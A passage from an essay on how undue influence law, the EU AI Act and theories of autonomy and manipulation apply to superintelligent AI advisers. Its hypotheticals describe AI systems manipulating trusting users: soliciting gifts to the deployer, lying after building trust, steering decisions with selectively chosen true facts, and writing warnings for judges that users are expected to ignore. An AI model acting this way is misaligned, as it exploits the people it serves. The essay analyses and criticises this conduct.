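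Legislators could change this. The law already treats companies as persons, though a company has no feelings or thoughts apart from those of the people who run it. *HB 1769*, a bill introduced in the Missouri House of Representatives, would declare AI systems non-sentient and therefore deny them legal personality. But a lack of sentience does not rule out legal personality, since companies are not sentient either. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, defines sentience for AI as a mixture of problem-solving intelligence and self-awareness. Even if a system met that definition, lawmakers would still have to decide whether to let it own property.

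If they did, undue influence would be fairly easy to apply to it. A system that accepted a house from someone who depended on its advice would be in much the same position as Miss Skinner, and a court could order it to give the house back. If an honest human recipient would also have to return the gift, the judge wouldn't need to decide whether the system was conscious or had meant harm.

The greater danger is that companies would use legal personality to avoid liability. A deployer could have each assistant hold its own property, collect the profits, and leave it with nothing to pay users who sued. Ayres and Balkin insist that humans are always the real parties in interest, which is a good reason to keep the deployer liable even if its system can also be sued. Their view would be harder to defend if a system kept what it earned and no human controlled or profited from it. In that case, legal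 personality might give the woman a defendant that could pay her, but only if the law also required the system to hold enough assets or insurance.

### The European ban

The European Union regulates some AI influence directly. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits companies from supplying or using certain manipulative systems. A regulator has to show that:

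1. the system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
2. these have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision;
3. they cause someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken; and
4. the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

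Each of these requirements could exclude a claim that might succeed in equity. If the user simply trusts the assistant, it may use no manipulative technique. She may have sold at a fair price and suffered no significant harm. She may also have been willing to sell anyway, which would not defeat a claim of actual undue influence in England. The word "purposefully" leaves unclear whose purpose counts, although under the Act's preamble the company need not have intended the harm.

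Unlike a private claim, a ban lets a regulator act before anyone has signed anything. It also lets the regulator deal with a system that costs a million people £5 each, too little for any of them to bother suing. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

But the fine doesn't go to the user, and the Act does not itself undo her contract. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for a liability regime that would ease the burden of proof and compensate victims for psychological damage. It also proposes that the Act recognise emotional manipulation without requiring physical harm. The second change would mostly clarify the Act, because the preamble already refers to psychological health and financial interests. The liability proposal would make more difference to an injured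 user, but compensation for psychological damage would not return a house she had sold. To recover it, she would need to rely on national contract law and show why the buyer should lose it.

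## Would every choice made on a superintelligence's advice be voidable?

Suppose lawmakers settle whom to sue, so that somebody always answers for what an AI adviser does. The doctrine might then seem to prove far too much. It lets judges undo what a trusting person does under the sway of someone she can't match, and nobody could match a superintelligence. The argument runs:

1. Everyone who takes a superintelligence's advice stands in a relationship of influence with it.
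2. No independent adviser could match it.
3. So nobody could rebut a presumption that its influence was undue.
4. So every choice made on its advice is voidable.

If this is right, the woman who sold her house could seek to get it back, and so could anyone else who had sold anything after consulting the system. A farmer who bought seed on its advice could return it after a dry summer. Few people would trade on those terms. The conclusion is hard to believe, but each premise has some merit, and some transactions would be at risk of being set aside.

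### Being advised and being under influence

Knowing less than an adviser does not by itself put someone under the adviser's influence. Lord Nicholls asked whether one person had placed enough trust and confidence in the other, and users of the same system will differ in how much they trust it. One man might buy whatever it recommends, while his sister uses it to find cheap insurance and ignores its other suggestions.

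A court could avoid telling them apart by adding AI advisers to the relationships in which it presumes influence automatically, alongside doctors and solicitors. They would fit fairly well, since users often depend on them and nobody expects users to make large gifts to the deployer. But the case note *Undue reticence on undue influence* already objects that these automatic classes require judges to ignore the true facts, and that putting a conclusive presumption of influence inside a rebuttable presumption of its abuse is needlessly complicated. The objection would be stronger for AI advisers, because the new class would soon include almost everybody, the sister as well as the brother. Still, a great many users would be in the brother's position, so it is fair to grant the first premise for them.

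### What obedience proves

How often a user follows the system's recommendations is poor evidence of anything improper, though a judge who has to identify the dependent users will be tempted to use it.

Suppose a woman is right about 70% of yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether her roof will last another five years. Her adviser is right about 99% of them. Their errors are independent, meaning that her being wrong about a question makes the adviser neither more nor less likely to be wrong about it. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The adviser is right and she is wrong on 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.297 of the questions. She is right and the adviser is wrong on 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is therefore:

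0.297 / (0.297 + 0.007) ≈ 98%

In 1,000 questions they would disagree about 304 times, and she would be right in seven of those. If she can't tell which seven, she does best to give way every time, which makes her right 99% of the time instead of 70%. Transcripts would show that she never holds out against her adviser, but nobody has dominated her, and she would be foolish to behave differently.

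The result hardly depends on the errors being independent. Even if all the adviser's mistakes fell on questions she got right, the adviser would still be right in about 97% of their disagreements. The result depends much more on whether the percentages fit the question at hand. On questions about her own family, she might be right 95% of the time and the adviser 80%. By the same calculation, the adviser would then be right in only about 17% of their disagreements, and its excellent record on roofs would be a bad reason for her to give way.

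This is only an illustration, and it fails for questions of value. If she asks whether to leave her money to her sister or to a hospice, there is no agreed answer to score the adviser against. Even if the adviser predicted exactly what each would do with the money, she would still have to decide which mattered more to her.

The calculation also fails for a dishonest adviser, because it assumes the mistakes are accidental. A dishonest system could answer 99 small questions truthfully and then, when she trusts it most, lie about whether she should sign over her savings. It would still have been right 99% of the time.

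Obedience can therefore help to show that someone trusts her adviser, but it is weak evidence that the adviser has abused that trust. *Conceptualising 'Undue Influence' in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities* (Craigie, 2021) cites a suggestion by Wayne Martin and colleagues that other people's influence on a decision can even enhance a person's autonomy.

### Ordinary transactions

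The argument leaves out the requirement that the transaction call for explanation. Lord Nicholls pointed out in the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001) that a client's agreement to pay his solicitor's reasonable fees does not call for explanation. Subscribing to an AI adviser is much the same, and so is buying a new boiler at the usual price because the adviser recommended it.

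Selling a house at market value would normally pass as well, since people do so for ordinary reasons. If the woman sold hers to the deployer for half its value, a judge would want to know why. Transactions like that would be a very small part of what people do on a superintelligence's advice, so the fourth step fails even if everything before it is true.

### An adviser who knows less

The second premise is probably true, but it matters less than it seems to. Hughes, in *Presumed Undue Influence*, describes independent advice as "neither necessary nor sufficient". If a woman was already planning to sell her house before she first used the system, she has good evidence that it did not produce her intention, whether or not she saw a solicitor. Judges who do look for independent advice have never required the adviser to be the influencer's equal.

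Miss Skinner knew far more about the religious life than most solicitors, but a solicitor could have explained Miss Allcard's legal position to her without having any opinion about holy poverty. Lord Justice Lindley, in a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted in Mr Pritler's case, said an outsider could have told her that her promise to give up her property did not bind her in law, that her vows had no legal validity, and that she would be unable to get the property back if she gave it away and later left. The lawyer in *Inche Noriah* failed his client because he did not find out what else she owned, and being better at business than her nephew would not have helped.

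A solicitor who advises the woman about her house does not need to understand why the system predicts that prices will fall. He can ask where she will live, whether the buyer has paid the deployer, and whether she could let the house instead. His advice matters because it comes from outside "the suspected atmosphere", as Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton put it in *Re Coomber*.

But sometimes the only reason to sell will be a forecast that no human can assess. The solicitor can then explain what she would lose if the forecast is wrong, but not how likely that is, so he can't properly advise her whether to sell. She may also listen to him and still believe the system, because he seems slow and ill-informed beside it. Advice has to free the client from the influence as well as inform her, and a human adviser could fail to free her through no fault of his own, because she has stopped taking human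 advice seriously.

So some presumptions would be very hard to rebut, particularly for large gifts to the deployer. The third step is false because it extends this to every presumption.

### Choices that stand

Many choices made on a superintelligence's advice would fall outside the rule for gifts and contracts. A will, for example, is invalid for undue influence only if someone coerced the testator, and a superintelligence that convinces her has not coerced her, however much better it argues than she does.

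Undue influence doctrine fits votes even less well, because a vote isn't a gift or a contract, and nobody holds property that a judge could order returned. This is true even if someone votes exactly as the system recommends, or a whole country adopts a constitution that the system drafted. People probably should worry about a superintelligence's influence on elections, but the remedy must come from electoral and constitutional law.

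Even the transactions that are voidable stand until somebody challenges them, and most people who took good advice would have no reason to complain.

### Who would advise her to sue?

This last reply assumes that people who do have reason to complain will notice. Miss Allcard left the sisterhood and eventually decided to sue. A woman who relies on a superintelligence may never stop using it, and if she begins to regret a gift to the deployer, she will probably ask the system whether she should try to get the gift back.

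*Rescuing 'Fiduciary' Undue Influence Law in Australia?* (Bigwood, 2026) discusses a case that shows how long influence can last. Mr Wu was 85, had poor English, and deferred to his wife in financial matters. In 2009 the couple gave their house in Canberra, his only significant asset, to Angela, the daughter they favoured. Mrs Wu died in 2018 after 55 years of marriage, and he sued in 2020. In 2024 the Australian Capital Territory Court of Appeal found that he had acted under his wife's undue influence. It decided that the delay gave Angela no defence, and awarded him a half share in the house.

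Mr Wu brought his claim after his wife died, but a superintelligence might never die. The years a person spends under its influence would not count against her as delay, but that would not help her if the influence never ends. Her heirs could sometimes sue instead, as Mr Pritler's cousin did, but by then they will probably be consulting the system too.

This is a serious problem, but it doesn't support the argument that judges would undo all of these choices. A transaction stays in place if people never use their right to undo it, so the danger would be that judges undo too few.

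### Explanations made to order

A superintelligence might also make a bad transaction look ordinary. It could suggest that a man give the deployer £1,000 a month for ten years instead of £120,000 at once, or help him write a touching letter about his reasons. It could even supply the reasons by spending a year convincing him that the deployer does more good than any charity, and he would then explain his gift fluently and sincerely.

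Judges have some protection against this because a good account of someone's motives does not show that he thought freely about his choice. Mr Pritler's gift, for example, failed even though he had good reasons for it.

Bigwood favours an approach that would be harder for a clever adviser to evade. On this traditional Australian view, the presumption is a precaution against abuse, which the American jurist Joseph Story called "preventive justice". Once the giver has shown a relationship of influence and a large enough gift, the recipient must prove that the giver's consent was free and informed, even if there is no reason to think misconduct was likely. Bigwood thinks the High Court treated the presumption in *Thorne v Kennedy* as an ordinary way of proving undue influence. He doubts that the traditional view survived that decision, but the judges in Mr Wu's case thought it had.

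Neither approach deals well with a gradual change in what people find normal. Chen-Wishart argues, in Craigie's summary, that in a society that greatly values deference to parents, a decision reflecting it is unlikely to count as unduly influenced. If people come to think it natural to give money to the company whose system guides them, these gifts will no longer call for explanation, and the law will protect people less because more of them are under the same influence. A judge could instead ask what users ought to expect of their advisers, but might then be enforcing a standard that few people still share.

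### An operation

Under the doctrine, the answer depends on the kind of choice. Suppose a choir singer has a growth in her throat. Her AI adviser recommends surgery that would probably lengthen her life but might end her singing. Neither the adviser nor its deployer gains anything from her decision. She agrees to the operation because the adviser has always been right about her health.

The gift rule could undo little here, because she has paid a surgeon his usual fee and no court can reverse an operation. She could only challenge her consent, which is what makes the operation lawful. Craigie cites Ryan Morgan and James Devenney, who found that the law allows considerable pressure on a patient, although guidance to doctors treats any pressure as unacceptable. A system could therefore advise her badly by professional standards without invalidating her consent. Her decision would also stand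 under the coercion test for wills, applied by analogy, because the system convinced her.

Birks and Chin might say that the singer depends on the system so much that her judgment is impaired, but it is hard to see what anyone should give back. On Bigwood's account there is no exploitation, though there could be a failure to protect her if the system never mentioned other treatments. Chen-Wishart could say that patients are entitled to rely on medical advice, and that this adviser did what she relied on it to do.

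The law seems right to leave the decision alone. But the system's track record covers only how long she is likely to live with each treatment, not how much singing is worth to her. If it also decided that for her without telling her, she has a complaint, but the law of undue influence would not help her with it.

### A gift to the deployer

A widower who lives alone has talked to his AI assistant every day for three years. He asks how he can thank it, and it replies that the company behind it would put a gift to good use. He sends the company £180,000 of his £200,000 savings.

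The gift rule applies here because he trusted the assistant, and ordinary people don't give 90% of their savings to a company that sells them a service. The company would have to show that he thought about the gift freely and with full information, and it could hardly rely on the assistant's explanation for that. It should have refused the money until he had seen a solicitor, who could tell him that he owed nothing beyond his subscription and might need his savings for a care home. If he then asked the assistant whether the solicitor was right, the solicitor's advice might not have freed him from the assistant's influence at all.

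All three rationales support returning the money. His dependence impaired his judgment, and the company took a large benefit without protecting him. The relational account adds that the company shouldn't be able to accept a gift he made because the assistant behaved like a friend, then say it was only selling software and owed him only what a seller owes a customer.

If the widower left the company the same sum by will, the company would probably keep it. Encouraging a grateful old man to leave someone money in his will is lawful persuasion. A judge would examine the will more closely if the assistant had drafted it, as judges do when a solicitor drafts a will that benefits himself, but would only need to be satisfied that the widower knew and approved its contents. He would at least keep his savings for life and could change his mind, although that freedom would protect him less because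 he consults the company's assistant every morning.

### A legacy to a cause the adviser praised

A retired teacher with no children asks the system which charities do the most good. It praises one that distributes mosquito nets, and over several weeks it answers her objections. The system has no connection with the charity. She leaves the charity everything.

Her will is valid under the coercion test, and this seems correct. On the exploitation account, nobody has gained anything improperly. On the relational account, she asked for advice about charities and got it. Only Birks and Chin's account raises a doubt, because she may have adopted the adviser's opinion without being able to judge it. But she raised objections and listened to the replies, which is more than many testators do.

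A lifetime gift to the same charity would be less secure. Angela lost half the house in Canberra whether or not she knew of her mother's influence, because she had given nothing for it. The charity would also have given nothing, and if the teacher gave away her only home, her trust in the system could be enough to raise a presumption of undue influence.

Judging wills one at a time also misses the combined effect of an adviser that talks to everybody. Suppose the system praised the same charity to a million testators and one in a hundred left it £5,000. The charity would receive £50 million, and every one of the wills would be valid. If the system chose the charity badly, or chose it to please its deployer, a judge deciding whether a particular testator was coerced would have no way to see that.

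### Authority over everything

An elderly man follows the system's recommendation and signs a document that lets it run his finances, his house and his care for the rest of his life, even after he loses capacity. The deployer holds the legal authority because the system cannot.

Giving a system authority over all his affairs on that system's own advice is unusual enough to call for explanation, even though he has given nothing away yet and many people sensibly grant such powers to a son or daughter. According to Gutierrez (2026), in *Moving beyond the hallmarks of undue influence*, Canadian courts can invalidate a power of attorney for undue influence, as they can a will or a transfer of property.

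The coercion test gives little protection here, because whoever controls a person's property can change who inherits it without changing the will. Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013) describes a mother who gave her daughter, who was also her sole attorney, money to buy a house with her husband. As a result, two gifts in the mother's will to her sons and others failed. The judge found no evidence that the daughter had coerced her mother or turned her against her sons. But the rule for lifetime transfers is stricter. The Estates Gazette reports that a daughter lost a dispute of this kind because she could not persuade the court that her mother had acted independently, and the court would not give her the benefit of any doubts.

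Birks and Chin would ask about the man's judgment when he signed, since he will exercise very little afterwards. There was a similar disagreement over whether Miss Allcard's free decision to join the sisterhood justified the gifts she made as a member. On the exploitation account, nobody has wronged him yet. On the relational account, a deployer that accepts so much control owes him very careful loyalty, and it could start by telling him to keep some decisions for himself. Bigwood's preventive reasoning fits this case best, because once the man has lost capacity he cannot dismiss the deployer or complain. A judge could reasonably undo the arrangement before anything had gone wrong.

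### Safeguards when nobody can check the advice

An obvious safeguard is to consult a second system from another maker. If each system is wrong about 1% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 questions. But makers use similar data and methods, so their systems may share errors. If the second system shares half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong once in 200 questions, which is fifty times as often. And if the systems disagree, the user has to choose between two advisers she can't assess. Experiments on opposed advisers suggest that hearing both helps mainly when one of them can point to something she can check.

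A second system is more useful against a conflict of interest, provided its maker has no stake in the first company, because it won't share the first system's reason to favour a gift to the deployer. The user should also give it the facts herself. If it relies on the first system's summary, it will be as poorly informed as Mr Pritler was about his own savings.

A rule that bars someone from benefiting doesn't require anyone to assess the advice. Under the current law of wills, if someone witnesses a will that leaves her £10,000, the will is valid but her gift fails, and no judge has to consider whether she influenced the testator. The Law Commission wants to extend this rule to a witness's cohabitant, and to anyone who signs the will on the testator's behalf, because they have the same conflict of interest. It would also let a judge save the gift if that is just and reasonable given the person's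 conduct.

A similar rule could cancel any gift or legacy to a deployer whose system had advised on it. The rule would cancel some sincere thank-you gifts, but companies don't need gifts from their customers. If it covered only the deployer, the system could easily evade it by recommending a gift to the deployer's foundation. It would therefore need to cover gifts to affiliates and secret commissions, which Marks's proposed duty of loyalty would also forbid. The rule would not help the singer, whose adviser gained nothing.

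Delay gives persuasion time to wear off. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the effect of a single conversation had gone within months. But if someone talks to the same adviser every day, each conversation may renew the effect. Mr Pritler thought about his gift for nearly a year, but Lord Justice Ward said that this added nothing because Mr Pritler was in the relationship with Mrs Osborn throughout. A waiting period should therefore include some time away from the adviser, or at least a conversation with somebody else. It makes sense for large gifts and grants of lasting authority, which can usually wait, but much less sense for urgent surgery.

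It has long been hard to prove what happened in private, and records would help. The Law Commission wants solicitors and will writers to keep good evidence of how they assessed a client's capacity. An AI adviser can record every word, along with the deployer's instructions and the alternatives it considered but left out.

A transcript won't show how much the user trusted the system or what she thought when the conversation ended. A superintelligence that knows a judge may read the record could also add warnings for the judge's benefit that it expects the user to ignore. Someone other than the deployer should hold a copy of the transcript, and a deployer that has lost its own copy should find it harder to rebut the presumption. The Victorian father in Lord Nicholls's example didn't try to explain his children's pledge or appear in court, and the children won.

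## When an advised choice is still a person's own

The choir singer's consent to her operation was valid, but years later she may still wonder whether she decided to have it or just went along. A judge doesn't need to settle that. A decision can also be a person's own without being legally valid. An English will normally needs two witnesses, so if a man thinks for years about who should inherit and then signs his will alone, the decision is entirely his own but has no legal effect.

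Philosophers call this kind of ownership autonomy. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe it as the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own. They report wide agreement that this requires both competence, which includes memory, planning and self-control, and authentic values, meaning values that nobody has distorted or illegitimately influenced from outside. Like "unduly" in law, "illegitimately" does not specify which kinds of influence are wrong.

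Suppose a woman of 42 runs the only pharmacy in a small town. She tells the superintelligence she has consulted for years about her mortgage and her bad back that she has begun to find the work dull. Over several months it asks about her childhood, her friends and her weekends. Then it tells her that she would be happier as a landscape gardener. She finds its explanation convincing, although she can't check its prediction. She closes the pharmacy, retrains, and earns about half what she did before. The adviser told her nothing false, and neither it nor its deployer gained anything. Two years later she is glad she changed careers.

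### Endorsement on reflection

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he rejects, whereas a willing addict acts on a desire he wants to have. Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) similarly ties autonomy to a person's capacity to reflect on her desires and accept them or try to change them.

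The pharmacist passes this test easily. She wants to garden, and she is happy for that desire to run her life.

But an adviser skilled enough to make her want to garden may also be able to make her glad that she wants to. She could ask whether she approves of her own approval, but the adviser might have produced that too, and there is no obvious place to stop. Dworkin had tried to address this difficulty in the 1970s by requiring "procedural independence", which means that the person's reflection must itself be free of influences such as hypnosis and manipulation. This requirement is sensible, but it assumes that we can already tell which influences spoil reflection.

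People who build these systems also face this difficulty in practice. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes possible recommender systems that companies would train to serve users' long-term endorsement and considered values instead of keeping them scrolling. This would be a clear improvement, but such a system could score well either by helping people do what they would endorse or by teaching them to endorse whatever it recommended. The pharmacist's contentment after two years would look like success in both cases.

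Parents and teachers also shape what people approve of, so an outside origin can't by itself disqualify an endorsement. The objection shows only that endorsement doesn't guarantee autonomy; a lack of endorsement is still strong evidence that a choice isn't the person's own. If the pharmacist hated gardening and felt unable to stop because the adviser had told her to do it, few people would call the choice hers.

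### How the desire was formed

John Christman judges whether a desire is a person's own by looking at its history. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is her own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. This holds only if nothing blocked her reflection and she is not deceiving herself. In later work he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire once she thought about how she came to have it.

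To apply this, one could show the pharmacist the adviser's full planning record. It might show that the adviser raised the subject of her grandmother's allotment on Sunday evenings, when she was dreading the week ahead, because she became lively whenever she mentioned it. On Christman's account, the career change is her own if she shrugs and says that a good friend would have done the same, but not if she is appalled. Leaving the verdict to her is attractive.

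The advised person, however, must judge the record with a mind the adviser has been shaping for years. In 1874 Miss Allcard would probably have approved of how she came to take her vows, but by 1885 she was suing. Christman can say that the rule of obedience had blocked her reflection in 1874, but his account then depends mostly on his proviso about blocked reflection, and an adviser that people enjoy talking to may block reflection much less visibly than a convent does.

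The test can also go wrong in the other direction. A proud man might disown his love of running when he learns that his sister got him started with some well-aimed praise, though nothing much seems wrong with how he acquired it.

### Responsiveness to reasons

On a third approach, whether a choice is a person's own depends on what would have changed her mind. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) as an account of moral responsibility, but the idea also applies to autonomy. On their view, a person controls an action when it comes from a process of her own that would have responded, in at least some circumstances, to a good reason for doing otherwise. A compulsive hand-washer who would keep washing even in scalding water fails this test.

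The pharmacist passes the test if she would have stayed in pharmacy on learning that local gardeners couldn't find work. If she does whatever the adviser recommends, her decision would still have changed with the facts, but only because the adviser would have noticed the lack of work and advised her to stay. That kind of reliance isn't always a problem, since a man who leaves the house when the smoke alarm sounds is responding to the fire. But it also matters whether she would have refused any of the adviser's possible recommendations. If she would have taken up a career that plainly didn't suit her just as readily, she was following the adviser without weighing the reasons herself.

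An adviser can also change what a person counts as a reason. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes a hypothetical AI that brainwashes someone into deeply wanting to make as many paperclips as possible. The victim then carries out a very clever plan for making them. The example is meant as an objection to a definition of agency, but it is just as much a problem for the view that a choice is someone's own if she responds to reasons, because the victim responds to every reason that bears on paperclips. Responsiveness seems to be a good test of whether someone is thinking but a poor test of where her aims came from.

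### Living under someone else's power

Marina Oshana thinks all of these accounts focus too much on the person's mind. In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), she considers a man who willingly becomes a slave and is content. On her view, he is not autonomous even if he has thought it over carefully, because someone else now decides how he may live. She thinks autonomy requires the ability to reflect, a range of real options, and some security against other people's interference.

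A related idea is the republican conception of liberty as freedom from unaccountable power, which *Digital Domination* (2025) applies to advertising and social media algorithms. People subject to these algorithms have little power over them in return.

Whether the pharmacist counts as autonomous therefore depends on facts that the other accounts ignore. If she can drop the adviser or switch to another, and somebody must answer for it when the deployer changes how it behaves, she is much like a patient with an excellent doctor. But if the same system also decides who gets business loans and places on retraining courses, and all her friends consult it, she may be unable to bear the consequences of refusing its advice. Oshana would then doubt her autonomy even if the advice was good and she was grateful for it.

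Oshana's view explains why power can matter before anyone abuses it. But critics, including Christman, object that it denies autonomy to people, such as some nuns, who have thought hard about a life of obedience and want it. The view also seems too sweeping if nobody can escape a superintelligence's power, because it would deny autonomy even to a man who considers the superintelligence's advice for a year and rejects it.

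But Oshana mainly describes an autonomous life, and a person whose life isn't autonomous may still make a particular decision herself. So her account is a better guide to how a society should arrange AI advice than to whether the choice of gardening was the pharmacist's own.

### Two accounts of manipulation

Each account except perhaps Oshana's has trouble with an adviser that influences the person's judgment itself, so it would help to know which kinds of influence are manipulative. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions, and the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. A mugging isn't manipulation under this definition, because the mugger wants his victim to know what he is doing.

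Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) instead describes manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of the standards for good thinking and feeling, as the manipulator understands them. Under these standards, for example, beliefs should fit the evidence, and guilt should fit what one has done.

The two accounts differ on a mother who sighs and tells her son not to worry about her, though she will be spending Christmas alone again. He can see what she is doing and feels guilty anyway. Most people would call this manipulative even though nothing is hidden, and Noggle can explain why if she knows her son has nothing to feel guilty about. The accounts also differ on a dentist who plays quiet music to calm his patients without saying so. The influence is hidden, but Noggle would not object because it replaces needless fear with a more fitting feeling.

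### Could it have argued her into the opposite choice?

Now suppose the adviser told the pharmacist only true things, but could have convinced her to keep the pharmacy by telling her different true things.

A small calculation shows how this is possible. Six facts bear on her decision, three in favour of gardening and three against. She starts at even odds that gardening is the better life. Each fact in favour doubles those odds, and each fact against halves them.

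- If she hears only the three facts in favour, the odds become 8 to 1, and she is about 89% confident in gardening.
- If she hears only the three against, the odds become 1 to 8, and she is about 11% confident.
- If she hears all six, she is back at 50%.

The adviser can thus lead her to almost any conclusion without lying. The calculation assumes that the facts are independent and that she doesn't know the adviser is selecting them. If she knew, she would discount what it told her, as a jury discounts a barrister's closing speech.

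This selection can count as manipulation on both accounts, because it is hidden from her and leaves her 89% confident when the evidence supports 50%. But if the adviser left out three facts because it thought them trivial, Noggle would consider that a mistake rather than manipulation.

The case is harder if the adviser mentions all six facts, the considerations are balanced, and she would have agreed to whichever option it recommended last. The adviser might announce that it is about to recommend gardening. Then nothing is hidden, she believes nothing she shouldn't, and she could reasonably choose either option. This isn't manipulation under either account, but the adviser seems to have made the part of the decision that was left to her.

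Still, an adviser isn't a manipulator merely because it could persuade someone either way. Most good barristers could do that, and they can sincerely advise their friends. But the pharmacist's conviction is weak evidence when her adviser has this ability, because she would have felt just as sure about staying if it had argued for that. What matters is what would have led the adviser to argue the other way. If it would have done so only if she had a different temperament, its advice depends on something relevant about her. That isn't true if it would have done so because a pharmacy chain had paid the deployer, though the conversation could feel the same to her in both cases.

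She can run part of this test herself by opening a fresh conversation and asking for the best case for staying. If that case also convinces her, she should stop treating her conviction as a guide. She could instead rely openly on the adviser's record, or base her decision on something she can assess, such as a summer spent working for a gardener.

The AI safety researcher doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between good counsel and manipulation. The researcher considers several ways to do it, including the following:

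- Compare what the person wants after the advice with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. This fails because even plain true information changes what people want.
- Require the AI not to care what she ends up wanting. But an adviser can't explain something difficult without caring whether she understands it, and what she comes to understand will affect what she wants.
- Ask whether the AI pushes her towards or away from what she would conclude with unlimited time to reflect. The researcher thinks this worth considering, but does not know how to train an AI to aim at it.

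The researcher suspects that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. The researcher also suspects that the ordinary concept depends on an incoherent picture of free will, in which a person's choices have no earlier causes.

The first suspicion is often right. The second seems too strong, since Noggle's account needs only standards of good thinking, and a caused belief can still fit the evidence. The researcher also wants a definition precise enough to build into a machine, which is a demanding requirement. Lord Nicholls could not define undue influence precisely, but judges can still recognise clear cases.

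### Deferring on facts and on values

The pharmacist deferred to the adviser on several questions. Some were factual, such as whether her back could stand the digging. Deferring to a much more reliable adviser on factual questions is sensible, and the decision is still as much her own as if she had relied on a weather forecast. She also had to decide how much income to give up for work she enjoyed, and whether it was right to leave the town without a pharmacy.

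That last question is a moral one, and many philosophers find it odd to settle a moral question by taking someone's word for it. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. A reliable friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it without thinking further. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding. She couldn't explain the reasons in her own words, or use them to work out what to think about a slightly different case, such as leather shoes. Hills thinks this understanding matters because acting well includes acting for the right reasons.

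Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) asks why deferring to someone else's moral judgment seems odd. If there are moral facts and some people know them better than others, asking an expert about them should be as ordinary as asking when the train leaves. In later work, she argues that the apparent oddness counts somewhat against the view that there are objective moral facts.

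Critics reply that moral deference is less strange than it looks. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), points out that people ask their friends for moral advice all the time and are often right to take it. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argues that someone who refuses to defer to a more reliable judge can put other people's interests at risk for the sake of her own moral achievement. If closing the pharmacy would leave elderly patients without their medicine, they would reasonably want the pharmacist to follow good advice she doesn't understand rather than her own bad reasoning.

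Hills and Enoch can both be largely right, because the pharmacist may do the right thing by deferring and still not understand why it is right. If the patients' needs are urgent, she can defer today and try to understand the reasons afterwards. However, Enoch's argument requires her to know that the adviser is the better moral judge. She could check its judgments in cases where she is already confident, but this is a much weaker test than its record on roofs or knees.

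*AI as IA* (2025) suggests that if superintelligent moral advisers are possible, we may also expect superintelligent advisers on prudence, meaning what is good for the person being advised. Advice about prudence mixes facts and values, and the values are easy to miss. "You would be happier as a gardener" is a forecast that depends on whether happiness means enjoying most days or feeling proud of one's career at 80. The adviser could be right that she would enjoy her days as a gardener when she would have cared more about being proud of her career. If it tells her what each life would probably be like and lets her decide how to compare them, she can defer to its forecast and still make the choice herself.

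### Advice that people are free to refuse

*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) gives the most optimistic view of AI advice. Sunstein, a legal scholar who co-wrote *Nudge*, defends AI "choice engines" that supply missing information and correct for people's biases while leaving them free to choose differently. He argues that these engines can both increase welfare and preserve autonomy, partly because they can adapt to what each person cares about. He also wants legal safeguards, because self-interested companies could use the same tools to deceive or manipulate people.

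On this view, the pharmacist has little reason to complain. She might have given too much weight to next year's income, and the adviser corrected for that while leaving all her options open.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that a right to refuse is of little use to someone who has lost the ability to judge when to use it. The essay distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what one wants, from autonomy, authorship of the standards by which one decides what to want. A choice engine steers people towards what they would choose with enough information and no biases, so it must classify some of their attitudes as biases. An engine might treat the pharmacist's reluctance to leave her customers as ordinary fear of change, when she could equally have seen it as loyalty. Once she accepts the engine's description, she will feel that she is becoming more rational.

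The essay also describes a ratchet in which the engine's better performance makes it more sensible to defer to it, and people who defer get less practice and fall further behind it. In one experiment it cites, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice exercises but 17% lower on a later exam without it. Another version of the tool, which gave hints prepared with teachers' help, largely avoided this harm, which suggests that losing the skill depends on how the help works. The result also may not carry over from school mathematics to running one's own life, where people get practice in so many small ways that one adviser may not remove it all.

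Buijsman and colleagues collect more evidence of this kind from skilled work. Financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers as they relied more on AI, and doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. Students wrote better comments on classmates' work with an AI tool, but did significantly worse once the researchers took it away. Buijsman and colleagues accept that some losses don't matter. A programmer who forgets how to write certain code but produces better programs with an assistant may have lost nothing he cares about. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

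Buijsman and colleagues also point out that, from the first use, AI systems often give no sign when they are failing. A radiologist can see that a patient breathed during a scan, so she knows not to trust the image. The pharmacist would have stopped at a prescription for ten times the usual dose, but nothing would have alerted her to a mistake in the advice about her career. Buijsman and colleagues suggest designs that warn users when an answer may be unreliable, divide the work sensibly between person and machine, and slow users down so that they think about their values. With a superintelligence, the warnings would probably have to come from the system itself, so they would help with honest errors but not with a dishonest adviser.

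### Questions instead of recommendations

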